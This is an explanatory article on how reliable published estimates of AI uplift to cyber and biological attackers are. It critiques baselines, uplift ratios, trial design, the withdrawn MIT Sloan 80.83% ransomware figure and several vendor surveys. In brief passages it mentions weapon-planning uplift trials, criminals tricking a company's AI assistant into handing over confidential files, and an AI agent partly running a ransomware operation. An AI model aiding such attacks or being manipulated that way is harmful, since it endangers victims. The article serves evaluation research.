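# How trustworthy are published estimates of AI uplift to attackers?

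## What an uplift estimate measures

AI uplift is the difference between what an attacker can achieve with access to an AI system and what the same attacker could achieve without it. Researchers use the term mostly in cybersecurity, where they worry that chatbots help criminals break into computers, and in biosecurity, where they worry that chatbots help people with little training get closer to making a biological weapon. AI developers, government institutes, universities and cybersecurity companies publish figures on uplift, but many of these figures measure something else.

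By one published count, 80.83% of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, involve AI. This figure doesn't show how much AI helps attackers, because the count contains no comparison and an attack that involves AI might have happened without it. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that did make a comparison. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, none with laboratory experience, attempted a common, harmless biology task lasting three days. Three of the five who could use OpenAI's ChatGPT o1 and the internet finished it at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. However, none of the volunteers was an attacker and the task was not an attack, so the trial doesn't directly measure how much AI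 helps attackers either.

### A comparison with a baseline

Nobody can watch one attacker make the same attempt twice, once with AI and once without. Researchers therefore compare groups of people, and the answer depends on what the group without the AI system may use instead. This is the baseline, and official definitions usually set it at an internet search. The UK AI Safety Institute, in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), asked how bad actors might use AI for harmful tasks "compared to the use of existing tools such as internet search". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which joins nine countries and the European Union, gives the same example of what it calls the "status quo". Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift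 Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, most of them from Amazon, add open literature and community forums. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

In practice, baselines vary much more than that. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run such trials. Some had limited their comparison groups to basic search, while others had allowed human experts or rival software. One interviewee noted that programmers already had autocomplete before AI coding assistants, so studies of those assistants measure the benefit over autocomplete. The same model may show a large benefit over library research but very little over last year's free chatbot.

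Some published judgements have no baseline. Before the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the UK institute worked with the security firm Trail of Bits to judge whether language models make cyberattacks easier for a novice. Experts scored the models on separate parts of an attack, but the institute acknowledged that it had not compared the scores with what people manage unaided. It concluded that there "may be a limited number of tasks" in which a model could help, and the design could hardly support a stronger conclusion. The institute also warned that the models were often wrong and might leave a novice worse off. Paskov and colleagues call "uplift" a misnomer because the effect can be negative.

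### Five quantities under one name

People report different things as uplift, as an invented example shows. Suppose that in one year, 1,000 inexperienced criminals each try to break into a company's network and extort money from it. A chatbot on the market answers 85% of the questions in a cybersecurity exam correctly, which is a measure of model capability on a test. Of the 1,000 criminals, 600 use the chatbot, so attackers' use of AI is 60%.

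Now suppose a trial shows that 20% of beginners can get a first foothold in a network on their own, and 50% can do it with the chatbot. The uplift in that task is 30 percentage points. To profit from a foothold, the criminal still has to spread through the network, disable the backups and collect the money. If the chatbot doesn't help with any of these steps, and one foothold in ten leads to a completed attack, then a user's chance of completing an attack rises from 2% to 5%. The 600 users complete 30 attacks instead of 12. The other 400 complete 8 in either case, so the year's total rises from 20 to 38.

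Estimating added harm also requires knowing how much each victim loses. Say the 18 extra victims are small firms that lose $10,000 each, while the other 20 lose $100,000 each. Attacks rise by 90%, but total losses rise by only 9%, from $2 million to $2.18 million.

| Quantity | Value in the example | Where such figures usually come from |
|---|---|---|
| Model capability on a test | 85% of exam questions | Developers' tests |
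| Attackers' use of AI | 60% of attackers, 79% of completed attacks | Incident counts, surveys, records of banned accounts |
| Uplift in a task | 30 percentage points | Trials with volunteers |
| Uplift in completed attacks | 3 percentage points per user, 18 attacks in all | Inference from task results |
| Added harm | $180,000 | Inference from all of the above |

A prevalence figure measures how many attacks or attackers involved AI, and it changes depending on which of the two is counted. Here 60% of attackers used AI, but AI featured in 30 of the 38 completed attacks, or 79%, which happens to be close to the published ransomware share. Only 18 of the 38 attacks happened because of AI. If the chatbot had been useless and the same 600 criminals had used it anyway, AI would still have featured in 12 of 20 attacks. A prevalence figure of 60% or 79% is therefore compatible with no uplift.

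A model's capability is also different from the uplift it gives users. Gupta and colleagues, an Amazon-led team, had non-experts write attack plans for four classes of weapon, with and without a model. Specialists then graded the plans without knowing which were model-assisted. Some model-assisted plans earned ratings equal to expert instruction, but the team could confirm a material uplift only for radiological weapons. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend that every trial include a third condition in which the AI system does the task alone. This would show whether the human contributed anything or merely passed on the system's work. The more an AI agent can do by itself, the closer its own test score comes to the performance of a novice using it.

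If an attack needs several steps in a row, the chance of completing it is the product of the chances at each step, given success so far. If help raises the chance at only one step, the overall chance rises by the same factor. Gains at several steps multiply. For example, if the chance at each of three steps rises 1.4-fold, from 50% to 70%, the chance of completing the attack rises 2.7-fold, from 12.5% to 34.3%. But if one step remains impossible for the attacker, help with the others does not raise the chance of success. The research organisation Epoch AI raised this last possibility about biological weapons in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, because the tests it reviewed arguably failed to measure physical bottlenecks. It was unsure how much weight the objection deserves.

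### Difference and ratio

An uplift estimate compares the chance of success without the AI system, p0, with the chance of success with it, p1. Researchers report uplift either as the difference, p1 − p0, or as the ratio, p1 / p0. A rise from 1% to 4% and a rise from 20% to 80% both have a ratio of 4, but the differences are 3 and 60 percentage points. Among 1,000 attackers, the first rise means 30 extra successes and the second means 600.

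Vaccaro and colleagues favour the ratio as the main measure. It has no units, so they argue that it allows comparison between studies that score performance differently, and a lay reader can grasp "five times better" at once. But p1 cannot exceed 100%, so the ratio cannot exceed 1 / p0. If the baseline is above 20%, the ratio can never reach 5, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of the smallest effect worth worrying about. An AI system that raised attackers' chance of success from 30% to 100% would therefore fall below that threshold.

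A baseline of zero makes the uplift ratio infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign of a new capability that turns a harmless person into a viable threat and calls for the closest scrutiny. Their reasoning is sound if the true baseline is zero, but a small trial may record zero successes by chance. If five people each have a 20% chance of success without AI, all five will fail about a third of the time.

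Many published ratios also compare scores rather than chances of success. Vaccaro and colleagues list several from Anthropic's trials, in which participants drafted plans for acquiring a bioweapon and graders marked the plans. The ratio for Claude Opus 4 is 2.5, meaning that plans written with its help got 2.5 times the marks of those written without it. Nobody knows how much that changes the odds that such a plan would work. The same list gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a ratio of 2.1 in one planning trial and 1.5 in another, so even a ratio for a named model is specific to a particular trial.

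### Luck, and what a test stands for

A randomised trial chooses at random which participants get AI access, so that researchers can attribute a difference in results to the AI. One group may still end up with more capable people by chance. The confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data. At Los Alamos, the difference at first attempt was 40 percentage points. Newcombe's method, a standard calculation for small groups, gives a 95% interval from about −16 to +73 points, which includes both a very large benefit and a moderate handicap.

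Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Romero-Severson and colleagues say their pilot had too little of it. Researchers disagree about how much is enough and which kind of error is worse. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Gipiškis and colleagues, 2026) offers 33 guidelines for designing and reporting such trials. To limit false alarms in a young field, it recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims, ten times stricter than the customary 0.05. Vaccaro and colleagues think that missing a dangerous model is the worse error, so they would keep 0.05 and demand 95% power. A trial that met both standards would need roughly 250 people in each group to detect a moderate effect (0.4 standard deviations). The median trial that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees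 had 110 people in total. Romero-Severson's team at Los Alamos would give up on significance testing for this purpose and record in detail where people get stuck. That is a reasonable way to learn how uplift works, but it doesn't give regulators a numerical estimate.

A larger sample does not improve construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures what it is supposed to measure. The mark for a written plan may be a good measure of planning but a poor one of the ability to carry the plan out. Romero-Severson and colleagues regard the gap between planning and execution as large for people without laboratory skills. One person whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed had the same worry about cybersecurity trials, saying that uplift shown on an unrealistic practice network hardly matters.

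Whether a task is realistic depends on which attacker it is meant to represent. A threat model is an explicit account of who might cause harm, by what steps, and what stops them now. Romero-Severson and colleagues call uplift "not well defined" in general and think it becomes clear only once researchers have specified a threat model. For a lone beginner with few resources, the measure could be whether he finishes a procedure in the time allowed. The Atlantic Council's *Hacking with AI* (2024) similarly divides the question of whether AI helps hackers by phase of attack and type of attacker.

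Uplift estimates are often used in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. One premise of such an argument might be "This model gives beginners no material help." To check it, a reader needs to know which tasks were tested, which beginners took part, and what they could use without the model.

### Four organisations, four senses of the word

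Gipiškis and colleagues compared how leading organisations use "uplift" and found that the definitions contradict one another. The research institute RAND, in *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025; GPAI means general-purpose AI), uses it for any increase, harmful or not, in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Security Institute uses it for the help that AI could give bad actors with harmful tasks in the real world. Anthropic also uses it for misuse, chiefly involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but Gipiškis and colleagues found no methodological definition in the system card they examined (the report a developer publishes with a model). OpenAI rarely uses the word and, according to Gipiškis and colleagues, uses it to mean a change in performance from one version of a model to the next, with no human in the comparison.

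The contrast is a little too sharp in places. Gipiškis and colleagues summarise the UK definition but leave out its comparison with internet search, which makes it a definition of uplift and not just of misuse. Anthropic has explained elsewhere that it measures a model's usefulness against "the most easily accessible alternative", the internet, and that it cannot learn enough about biological risk from quiz scores alone.

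The version-to-version sense of uplift is the most likely to mislead. If beginners succeed at a task 5% of the time with a search engine, 40% with last year's model and 42% with this year's, the new model's uplift is 2 percentage points over its predecessor and 37 over the search engine. A developer could truthfully report either figure. If the baseline moves up with every release, each step looks small while the total grows, a danger that one expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues compared to that of the boiling frog.

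### Who publishes the figures and who relies on them

Prevalence figures come largely from security vendors and from developers who ban abusive accounts. Estimates of uplift itself are scarcer because they need human volunteers. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI developers and listed such a trial only for Anthropic. Vaccaro and colleagues list earlier ones by OpenAI and Meta, and Amazon's has appeared since, but such trials are far from routine. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, nine were public, four were under review, and three were not expected to be published, for proprietary or security reasons.

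Legislators and companies rely on evaluations of AI models, of which uplift studies are one kind. Paskov and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires evaluations of the most advanced models, and that New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 require developers to report safety evaluations publicly. Developers' own rules for releasing models also include comparisons with a baseline. OpenAI has committed to tracking whether a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" towards a biological threat, and Anthropic to tracking whether a model could "significantly help" someone deploy a CBRN weapon. Vaccaro and colleagues, who collected these commitments, found that the companies test them with different tasks and criteria, so a pass at one company is not equivalent to a pass at another.

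## Counts of AI-enabled attacks in incident data

Most attacks leave little evidence of whether the attacker used AI. After a ransomware attack, an investigator can recover the malicious program, the logs and the ransom note, but usually can't tell from them whether someone polished the phishing email with a chatbot. Anyone counting AI-enabled attacks therefore needs a rule for which ones to include. One easy rule is to label criminal groups instead of individual attacks, and count every attack by a group that uses AI as AI-enabled.

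This rule produced the figure of 80.83% for ransomware. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) introduced the figure. The MIT Sloan School of Management released this working paper in April 2025 and withdrew it later that year, after security researchers had ridiculed it. Two of its four authors worked at MIT and two at Safe Security, a cybersecurity company. The paper is still worth examining because it contains enough numbers to rebuild the headline figure and see what it depends on.

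### From eight groups to 80.83%

Siegel and colleagues labelled eight ransomware groups as AI-enabled and counted all of their attacks, but don't describe checking any individual attack for signs of AI. They counted 815 attacks by LockBit, 548 by RansomHub, 314 by Akira, 189 by BlackBasta, 155 by ALPHV (also called BlackCat), 93 by Cactus, 84 by DragonForce and 74 by FunkSec. The total is 2,272, or 80.83% of the 2,811 attacks in their data. One of their tables swaps the counts for BlackBasta and ALPHV, which doesn't affect the total but suggests that nobody proofread this central table against the text.

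The paper presents 2,811 as the total number of recorded ransomware events, for 2024 in one place and for 2023–2024 in another. But its 2024 attack counts for ten groups also add up to exactly 2,811. Those ten are the eight groups behind the 80.83% figure plus Play, with 340 attacks, and Medusa, with 199. The total therefore seems to cover only ten groups in a single year, and 80.83% seems to be the eight groups' share of those ten groups' attacks. Elsewhere the paper attributes almost 80% of all ransomware attacks to the top ten groups. If that is right, there were about 3,500 attacks in all, and the eight groups' share falls to about 65%, even if every label is correct.

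The heading of the longer list labels all ten groups "AI associated", including Play and Medusa, which would make the share 100%. The paper doesn't explain why Play and Medusa are missing from the other table.

The yearly counts show that in 2023 the eight groups carried out 2,262 of the ten groups' 2,751 attacks, or 82.2%. By the paper's method, then, the AI-enabled share fell slightly from 2023 to 2024, although the paper describes AI's role as increasingly significant. The method could hardly have detected an increase in AI use. If an analyst labels each group once and applies that label to every year, the share depends on how many attacks each group carried out, not on whether its members started using AI.

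The list of incidents and the rule for labelling groups are unpublished, so an outside reader can redo the arithmetic but can't check the classification. The paper's table of contents lists no data appendix, and a footnote gives only the data's end date, February 2025.

### Changing the labels

Readers can check the evidence cited for each label. For four of the eight groups (LockBit, RansomHub, ALPHV and BlackBasta), the only source in the table of AI-enabled groups is an advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Without those four, 565 attacks remain.

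Akira accounts for 314 of the 565 attacks. Its label is based on a web page whose title describes the group as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025". That is a forecast for 2025, so it is a poor reason to classify attacks from 2024 as AI-enabled. The source cited for Cactus is a blog post by the security vendor Darktrace on how it detected and stopped one infection, and the source for DragonForce is a page on an attack against a single company. FunkSec has the most direct support, a report by the security vendor Check Point that describes the group's ransomware as AI-powered.

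| Groups counted as AI-enabled | Attacks in 2024 | Share of 2,811 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten in the longer list | 2,811 | 100% |
| The eight behind the published figure | 2,272 | 80.8% |
| Without the four that rest on CISA advisories | 565 | 20.1% |
| Without Akira as well | 251 | 8.9% |
| FunkSec only | 74 | 2.6% |

None of these percentages is an estimate of how many attacks involved AI. A group with a weak citation may have used AI heavily, and even FunkSec may not have used it in all 74 attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Why ‘AI-Powered’ Cyber-Attacks Are Not a Serious Threat …Yet* treats FunkSec as a real but isolated case, and says the finding was an assessment that the group had "probably" used generative AI to help develop its ransomware. But every row of the table covers the same incidents, so the range from 2.6% to 100% comes entirely from how they are labelled.

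Even correct labels wouldn't support the 80.83% figure, because a group that uses AI may not use it in every attack. If all eight groups used AI in at least one attack each in 2024, that would guarantee only that at least eight attacks were AI-enabled, or 0.3% of the total. To reach 80.83%, the groups would have had to use AI in all 2,272 of their attacks. If they used it in a quarter of them and nobody else used it, the share would be about 20%.

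### What the advisories contain

LockBit and RansomHub together account for 1,363 attacks, 60% of those labelled AI-enabled. CISA's advisory on RansomHub, *#StopRansomware* (2024), co-written with the FBI and other agencies, does not mention AI. It describes attackers who get in through phishing emails, known software flaws and password guessing, then use widely available tools to steal credentials and move through the network.

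*Understanding Ransomware Threat Actors* (2023), an advisory on LockBit from CISA and its partner agencies, mentions AI once, in a recommendation to train staff. It warns that systems such as ChatGPT make it harder to tell a malicious email from a legitimate one, but it doesn't report that LockBit used such a system. The most recent LockBit activity it records is from May 2023, so it couldn't have documented AI use in 2024.

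The two groups may still have used AI. CISA writes advisories to help defenders recognise and block intrusions, and a phishing email written by a chatbot would appear in them simply as phishing. But the advisories aren't evidence for the label. Siegel and colleagues cite other material elsewhere in the paper, including profiles of LockBit by two security vendors. They also list 29 threat actors that they say use AI, with a general reference to a Microsoft blog post and a list on the code-sharing site GitHub. They don't show which of those references supports the label for which group.

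Siegel and colleagues also list 117 attacks by RansomHub in 2023, but CISA's advisory dates the group's start to February 2024. CISA notes that the ransomware was previously called Cyclops and Knight, so the 117 may be attacks under those names. If so, Siegel and colleagues extended an AI label to an earlier operation without saying so.

### Why the group is a poor unit

Even a perfect list of which ransomware groups use AI would not show which attacks involved it, because groups such as LockBit and RansomHub rent out their software. A core team maintains the program, and affiliates pay a fee or a share of the ransom to use it in their attacks. CISA attributes the wide variation in LockBit attacks to the large number of unconnected affiliates. One affiliate may write every email with a chatbot while another never uses one, but the label "LockBit" covers both. Since the tool for building LockBit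 3.0 leaked in September 2022, even people outside the affiliate programme have been able to use it.

Affiliates also change groups. According to CISA, RansomHub recruited prominent affiliates from LockBit and ALPHV. An affiliate who has learned to use AI takes that skill to the new group, so AI use may follow individuals more closely than group names. Siegel and colleagues counted attacks but collected their evidence about groups.

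The number of attacks by each group is also uncertain. Counts often come from leak sites, where criminals name their victims. A 2023 CISA advisory warns that LockBit names only victims who refuse to pay the first ransom, sometimes months after the attack, and that some of the names are only allegations. France's cybersecurity agency handled 80 alerts about LockBit from July 2020 to the advisory's publication, and in about 13% of cases it could neither confirm nor rule out a breach. LockBit made up 27% of the ransomware activity that the French authorities tracked in the first part of 2023, but carried out 42% of the attacks in Siegel and colleagues' data for that year. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because they cover different victims and the second includes only ten groups. But because the labels are assigned by group, a source that captures more of LockBit's victims will show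 a higher share of "AI-enabled" attacks.

### From "utilizing AI" to "AI-driven"

Siegel and colleagues word their claim more strongly in the executive summary and subtitle than in the analysis. In the analysis, they write that 80.83% of events "were attributed to threat actors utilizing AI", which is close to what they counted. In the executive summary, they write that "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks", and the subtitle calls the attacks "AI-Driven". This wording implies that the attacks used AI and depended on it, but a group that has used AI may carry out an attack without it, or use it in an attack that doesn't depend on it.

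The paper also uses "AI" very loosely. It describes WannaCry and NotPetya as examples of "AI-powered self-propagating attacks". In both 2017 outbreaks, malware copied itself from one computer to the next, partly through a known flaw in Windows. Malware can do this by following fixed instructions, as computer worms have done since the 1980s. Another example is Clop, ransomware that targets valuable business documents and skips system files. It needs only a list of file types to do that. The paper also credits Emotet and Ryuk with "AI-like features", including guessing weak passwords by brute force.

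This is a failure of construct validity. If any kind of automation counts as AI, it is unsurprising that a high share of ransomware attacks is counted as AI-enabled, since ransomware has always used software to encrypt files. That share would also have little to do with the chatbots and agents whose release policymakers are considering.

### Spread, criticism and withdrawal

The stronger wording spread most widely. Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *AI and Cybersecurity* records that Stuart Madnick, the research group's co-director, told a members' conference in May 2025 that 80% of ransomware attacks were now AI-driven. In September, Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, reported that AI had "powered" 80.83% of the incidents, and added that the statistic wasn't theoretical. Rosenquist (2025) used the claim as his headline, *Artificial Intelligence Used in 80% of Ransomware Attacks*.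 According to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*, MIT Sloan published its own blog post titled "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence". By then, the qualification that the label applied to the attackers had disappeared.

Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, then called the paper "absolutely ridiculous". According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025), he objected that the paper described almost every major ransomware group as using AI without giving any evidence, and that this was untrue of the many groups he monitored. He also said that the CISA reports the paper cited for AI use never mention AI. This is correct for the RansomHub report and nearly correct for the LockBit one. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who halted WannaCry in 2017, said he burst out laughing at the title and laughed harder at the methodology.

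Beaumont claims more than his evidence supports. In remarks quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, he argues that incident response firms keep finding the same ways in, chiefly stolen credentials and unpatched devices at the edge of a network, and concludes that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing". But how an attacker got in doesn't show whether AI helped write the malware or choose the victim, and FunkSec appears to be at least one counterexample. His objection to the missing evidence still stands. According to a plausible explanation in Infosecurity Magazine, the study went wrong by assuming that a group known to have used AI for anything was also using it to create malware, although the leading groups already had capable programmers.

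Beaumont also alleged that several MIT academics, Siegel among them, sat on Safe Security's advisory board and that the paper didn't disclose this. The title page did identify two authors as Safe Security employees, so the company's part in the research was no secret. Techzine reports that two MIT professors were on the board and that Safe Security was funding the collaboration. The paper's advice to defenders includes AI-driven risk assessment, for which it cites a Safe Security web page. A financial interest of this kind is a reason to check a figure more carefully, but here the method fails regardless of who funded it.

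MIT Sloan took the paper down, put up a note that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews", and gave its blog post a more neutral title. Siegel told reporters that the authors were working on a new version as fast as they could. He said the paper's main points were that the use of AI in ransomware attacks is increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies can prepare. The second point is hard to reconcile with the paper, which gives the share of AI-driven attacks to two decimal places, as if somebody had already measured it. Infosecurity Magazine later described the withdrawal as temporary but didn't point to a revised version.

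Corrections didn't reach everyone who had read the original claim. TechRadar first covered the paper by reporting that only 20% of ransomware was not powered by AI. When the same journalist later reported the withdrawal, he wrote that several outlets had cited the figure but didn't mention that TechRadar was one of them. Pixel Envy noticed the omission and found that the earlier article still had no update or link to the new one.

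### CrowdStrike's 89%

In 2026 the security vendor CrowdStrike reported an 89% rise in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries". Here too the label describes the attacker, so the phrase, read literally, covers every attack by such an adversary, whether or not the attack used AI. Readers can't treat the figure as growth in AI-enabled attacks without knowing that CrowdStrike checked each attack for AI use, which the phrase doesn't establish. The threshold for the label also matters, because it could cover both an adversary that once asked a chatbot to translate an email and one that runs its intrusions with AI agents.

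A growth rate has a further weakness that a share doesn't, because it depends on when analysts labelled each adversary as AI-enabled. In Siegel and colleagues' yearly counts, attacks by AI-enabled groups rise by 0.4% from 2023 to 2024 if all eight groups carry the label in both years. If an analyst instead learns of LockBit's AI use at the start of 2024 and labels it only from then on, the 2023 count drops to 1,111 while the 2024 count stays at 2,272. Attacks by AI-enabled groups then appear to more than double, although the underlying attacks are the same.

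The 89% rise could reflect more use of AI, more attacks by the same adversaries for reasons unrelated to AI, or analysts getting better at identifying who uses AI. To separate these, CrowdStrike would have to publish the number of labelled adversaries in each year and the growth in attacks by those labelled in both. It would also need to publish the attack counts, because a percentage doesn't show how many attacks were added.

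## Surveys of victims and security staff

Researchers can ask victims whether attackers used AI, rather than infer it from the name of the criminal group. Several security vendors commissioned such surveys in 2025 and 2026. One result, in CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*, published on 14 October 2026, is close to the 80.83% in the withdrawn MIT Sloan paper. The two figures do not confirm each other, because the earlier one counts attacks by groups that an analyst had labelled, while the later one counts answers to a questionnaire.

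### How Semperis arrived at 84%

The 84% comes from Semperis' 2026 *Ransomware Risk Report*. Semperis sells products for protecting and recovering identity systems, which control who can log in to a company's network. THE Journal's *Ransomware Attacks Move Beyond Enterprise Systems to Theaten Employees' Families* (2026) says the research firm Censuswide questioned 1,200 IT and security professionals in nine countries in the first half of the year. All of them worked at organisations where ransomware had disrupted business, so the survey can't show how likely an organisation is to suffer an attack.

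Semperis divides the 84% into the 40% of respondents who reported an "AI-based" attack and the 44% who said attackers had exploited their organisation's own AI agents or systems. Both percentages are shares of the same 1,200 people, since every respondent was a victim.

Adding the two percentages (44% and 40%) is correct only if nobody reported both kinds of attack, as would be the case if each respondent could choose just one answer. If respondents could choose several, the share who reported at least one could be anywhere from 44% to 84%, and would be about 66% if the two experiences were unrelated. Semperis's summary page gives neither the question nor the answer options. A chart in THE Journal shows the two figures alongside results on defence: 49% of respondents said they had used AI successfully to detect or respond to attacks, and 23% said their AI tools had failed. The four percentages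 add up to 156%, so if they come from a single question, respondents must have been able to choose more than one answer. In that case, some of the 1,200 probably chose both kinds of attack.

The two parts also describe different problems. A criminal who tricks a company's AI assistant into handing over confidential files is exploiting a weakness in the company's defences, much like an unpatched server, and may have used no AI of his own. Only the 40% figure bears directly on how many victims faced attackers who used AI, and "AI-based" is as vague as CrowdStrike's "AI-enabled".

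As the claim spread, the 84% also changed from a share of victims to a share of attacks. The CBS News article first attributes the figure to "surveyed victims", which is close to what Censuswide counted, but its headline refers to 84% of attacks. Semperis makes the same change on its own page, writing that "84% of attacks weaponized AI in some way".

The share of victims that experienced an attack involving AI can differ from the share of attacks that involved AI, because many victims suffered more than one attack. *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 69% suffered several successful attacks in the previous year. If each of those organisations suffered exactly two attacks and the rest suffered one, there were 2,028 attacks in all. If 1,008 organisations (84%) experienced at least one attack involving AI, the share of attacks involving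 AI could be as low as 50%, if each of the 1,008 experienced only one such attack. It could be as high as 91%, if every attack on the 1,008 involved AI and the other organisations suffered only one attack each.

Semperis (2026) announced the results under a headline about "Increases in AI-Driven Attacks", but the new sample included only victims, unlike the previous year's. In Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* (2025), 78% of the organisations surveyed had been targets of ransomware, and attackers had succeeded against 56% of those, or about 44% of the whole sample. The report's key findings include no figure for attacks involving AI. Even if Semperis had such a figure for the whole 2025 sample, surveying only victims the next year could more than double it without any change in what attackers did.

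### What a victim can know

Ransomware victims know they have been attacked because the attackers demand payment, but they can rarely tell from the phishing email or the malware whether AI was involved. Investigators sometimes find clearer evidence. In *3AM Hits European Schools* (November 2026), Baciu described a ransomware operation run partly by a human and partly by an AI agent, and called it the first such case his team at the security vendor Bitdefender had investigated.

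Victims can therefore make two kinds of error: they may miss AI that the attacker used, or report AI that he didn't use. Let p be the true share of victims whose attackers used AI. Let s be the chance that a victim reports AI when it was there, and f the chance that a victim reports it when it wasn't. Then:

observed share = s·p + f·(1 − p)

A survey of 100 victims could find that 84% faced AI whether the true figure was 20% or 80%. In the first case, all 20 victims who faced AI report it, and 64 of the other 80 wrongly report it too. In the second, all 80 who faced it report it, along with 4 of the other 20.

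| True share (p) | True cases reported (s) | False cases reported (f) | Survey result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | any value | 84% | 84% |
| 20% | 100% | 80% | 84% |
| 50% | 100% | 68% | 84% |
| 80% | 100% | 20% | 84% |
| 100% | 84% | any value | 84% |

Without some knowledge of s and f, 84% is compatible with any true share. A larger survey wouldn't help, because it would only make the estimate of how many people report AI more precise. With 1,200 respondents, the chance error in that estimate is already only about two percentage points either way.

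The 40% figure for AI-based attacks has the same problem. It fits a true share of 25% if every real case is reported and a fifth of the other victims wrongly report AI. It also fits a true share of 80% if half the victims who faced AI never noticed and nobody wrongly reported it. The second possibility is plausible because criminals write emails and code, and they have the same reasons as anyone else to use a chatbot for these tasks. Most ransomware attacks in 2026 may well have involved AI "in some way", but victims can't easily confirm it.

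The Australian results show that the measure may do little to distinguish victims who faced AI from those who didn't. Lagonsin (2026) writes in *Ransomware gangs threaten Australian executives & families* that AI featured in every attack the study covered. If that 100% is a share of victims, either every Australian victim in the sample faced AI, or all those who didn't reported it anyway. The figure could also come from double counting, since two overlapping groups can add up to 100% even when some victims belong to neither.

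Error rates can also change over time. Suppose the true share stays at 20% and victims report every real case, but news coverage makes victims of other attacks more likely to blame AI, and f rises from 30% to 80%. The observed share then rises from 44% to 84%. Security managers may also prefer to blame a breach on an unusually sophisticated attacker rather than on a missed software update, though nobody has measured how often this happens in these surveys.

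A better questionnaire would offer "don't know" as an answer and ask what evidence the respondent had. Investigators could then examine a sample of the cases to estimate s, the share of attacks using AI that respondents report as using it, and f, the share of other attacks that they report as using AI. The true share is then (observed share − f) / (s − f). This works only if s and f differ, because if respondents report AI equally often whether or not attackers used it, their answers contain no information about the true share.

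### Three other vendor surveys

Three other security vendors have published survey figures on AI and ransomware. Proofpoint's *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* (2026) covers the effect of AI on attacks that respondents suffered. CrowdStrike's *76 Percent of Organizations Struggle to Match the Speed of AI-Powered Attacks* (2025) and Halcyon's *The Ransomware Gap in the AI Era* (2026) deal mostly with how security staff see the threat.

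| Survey | Who answered | Headline figure | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semperis, 2026 | 1,200 professionals at organisations that ransomware had disrupted | 84% experienced attacks that exploited AI in some way | Identity security and recovery |
| Proofpoint, 2026 | Ransomware victims within a sample of security staff | 65% said AI made the attack more effective | Email security |
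| CrowdStrike, 2025 | Organisations worldwide, sample size not in the announcement | 76% struggle to match AI-powered attacks | AI-powered security software |
| Halcyon, 2026 | 100 US security executives | 78% said AI has made ransomware attacks more effective | Defences against ransomware |

Proofpoint surveyed 953 security staff in 12 countries, according to the Japanese trade site クラウド Watch's *日本企業の7割がランサムウェア感染の経験あり、支払っても約4割が追加要求に直面* (2026). Some of their organisations had not been infected with ransomware, since the article's headline gives an infection rate of 70% for Japanese companies. The 65% therefore comes from fewer than 953 people.

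Proofpoint's figure looks more like an estimate of uplift than Semperis's, because "more effective" implies a comparison with the same attack without AI. To make that comparison well, respondents would have needed to know that the attacker used AI and how far the attacker would have got without it, but they saw only the attack that happened. A victim could compare the attack with an earlier one on the same organisation, but the attackers, defences and luck would all have been different.

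Proofpoint writes that victims "confirmed" AI's effect, while Palmer (2026), in *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness*, uses the more accurate "said". Palmer also quotes Proofpoint's report as finding that "evidence of AI involvement was the norm", but victims' opinions are weak evidence of that. Some of the victims' other answers rest on things they could observe. For example, 40% said the attack got past existing controls because the initial lure looked legitimate enough that the employee suspected nothing. This fits the theory that AI has improved phishing, but skilled criminals were fooling employees long before chatbots. Ryan Kalember, Proofpoint's chief strategy officer, was more measured, telling Palmer that AI "hasn't fundamentally changed ransomware", though it had improved the attacks that lead to it.

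CrowdStrike has worded its 76% survey finding in at least three ways. In the press release, 76% of organisations "struggle to match the speed and sophistication of AI-powered attacks". In *Ransomware Reality*, 76% of respondents find that the speed of such attacks makes it harder to stay prepared. On another CrowdStrike page, 76% find it harder to be fully prepared "in the age of AI". These claims differ, because a company can find preparation harder than it used to and still keep up. Respondents could agree with any of the three without having faced an attack involving AI, and 22% of them hadn't been hit by any ransomware in the past year.

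Halcyon surveyed 100 security leaders in the United States in January and February 2026. Of these, 78% thought AI had made ransomware more effective, while only 6% believed it had improved their own defences. Halcyon divides the first figure by the second and calls the result a "13:1 advantage" for attackers. The ratio compares how many leaders held each opinion and doesn't measure the size of either effect. If all 100 leaders thought AI had helped attackers by 1%, and one thought it had doubled the strength of their own defences, the same calculation would give attackers a 100:1 advantage.

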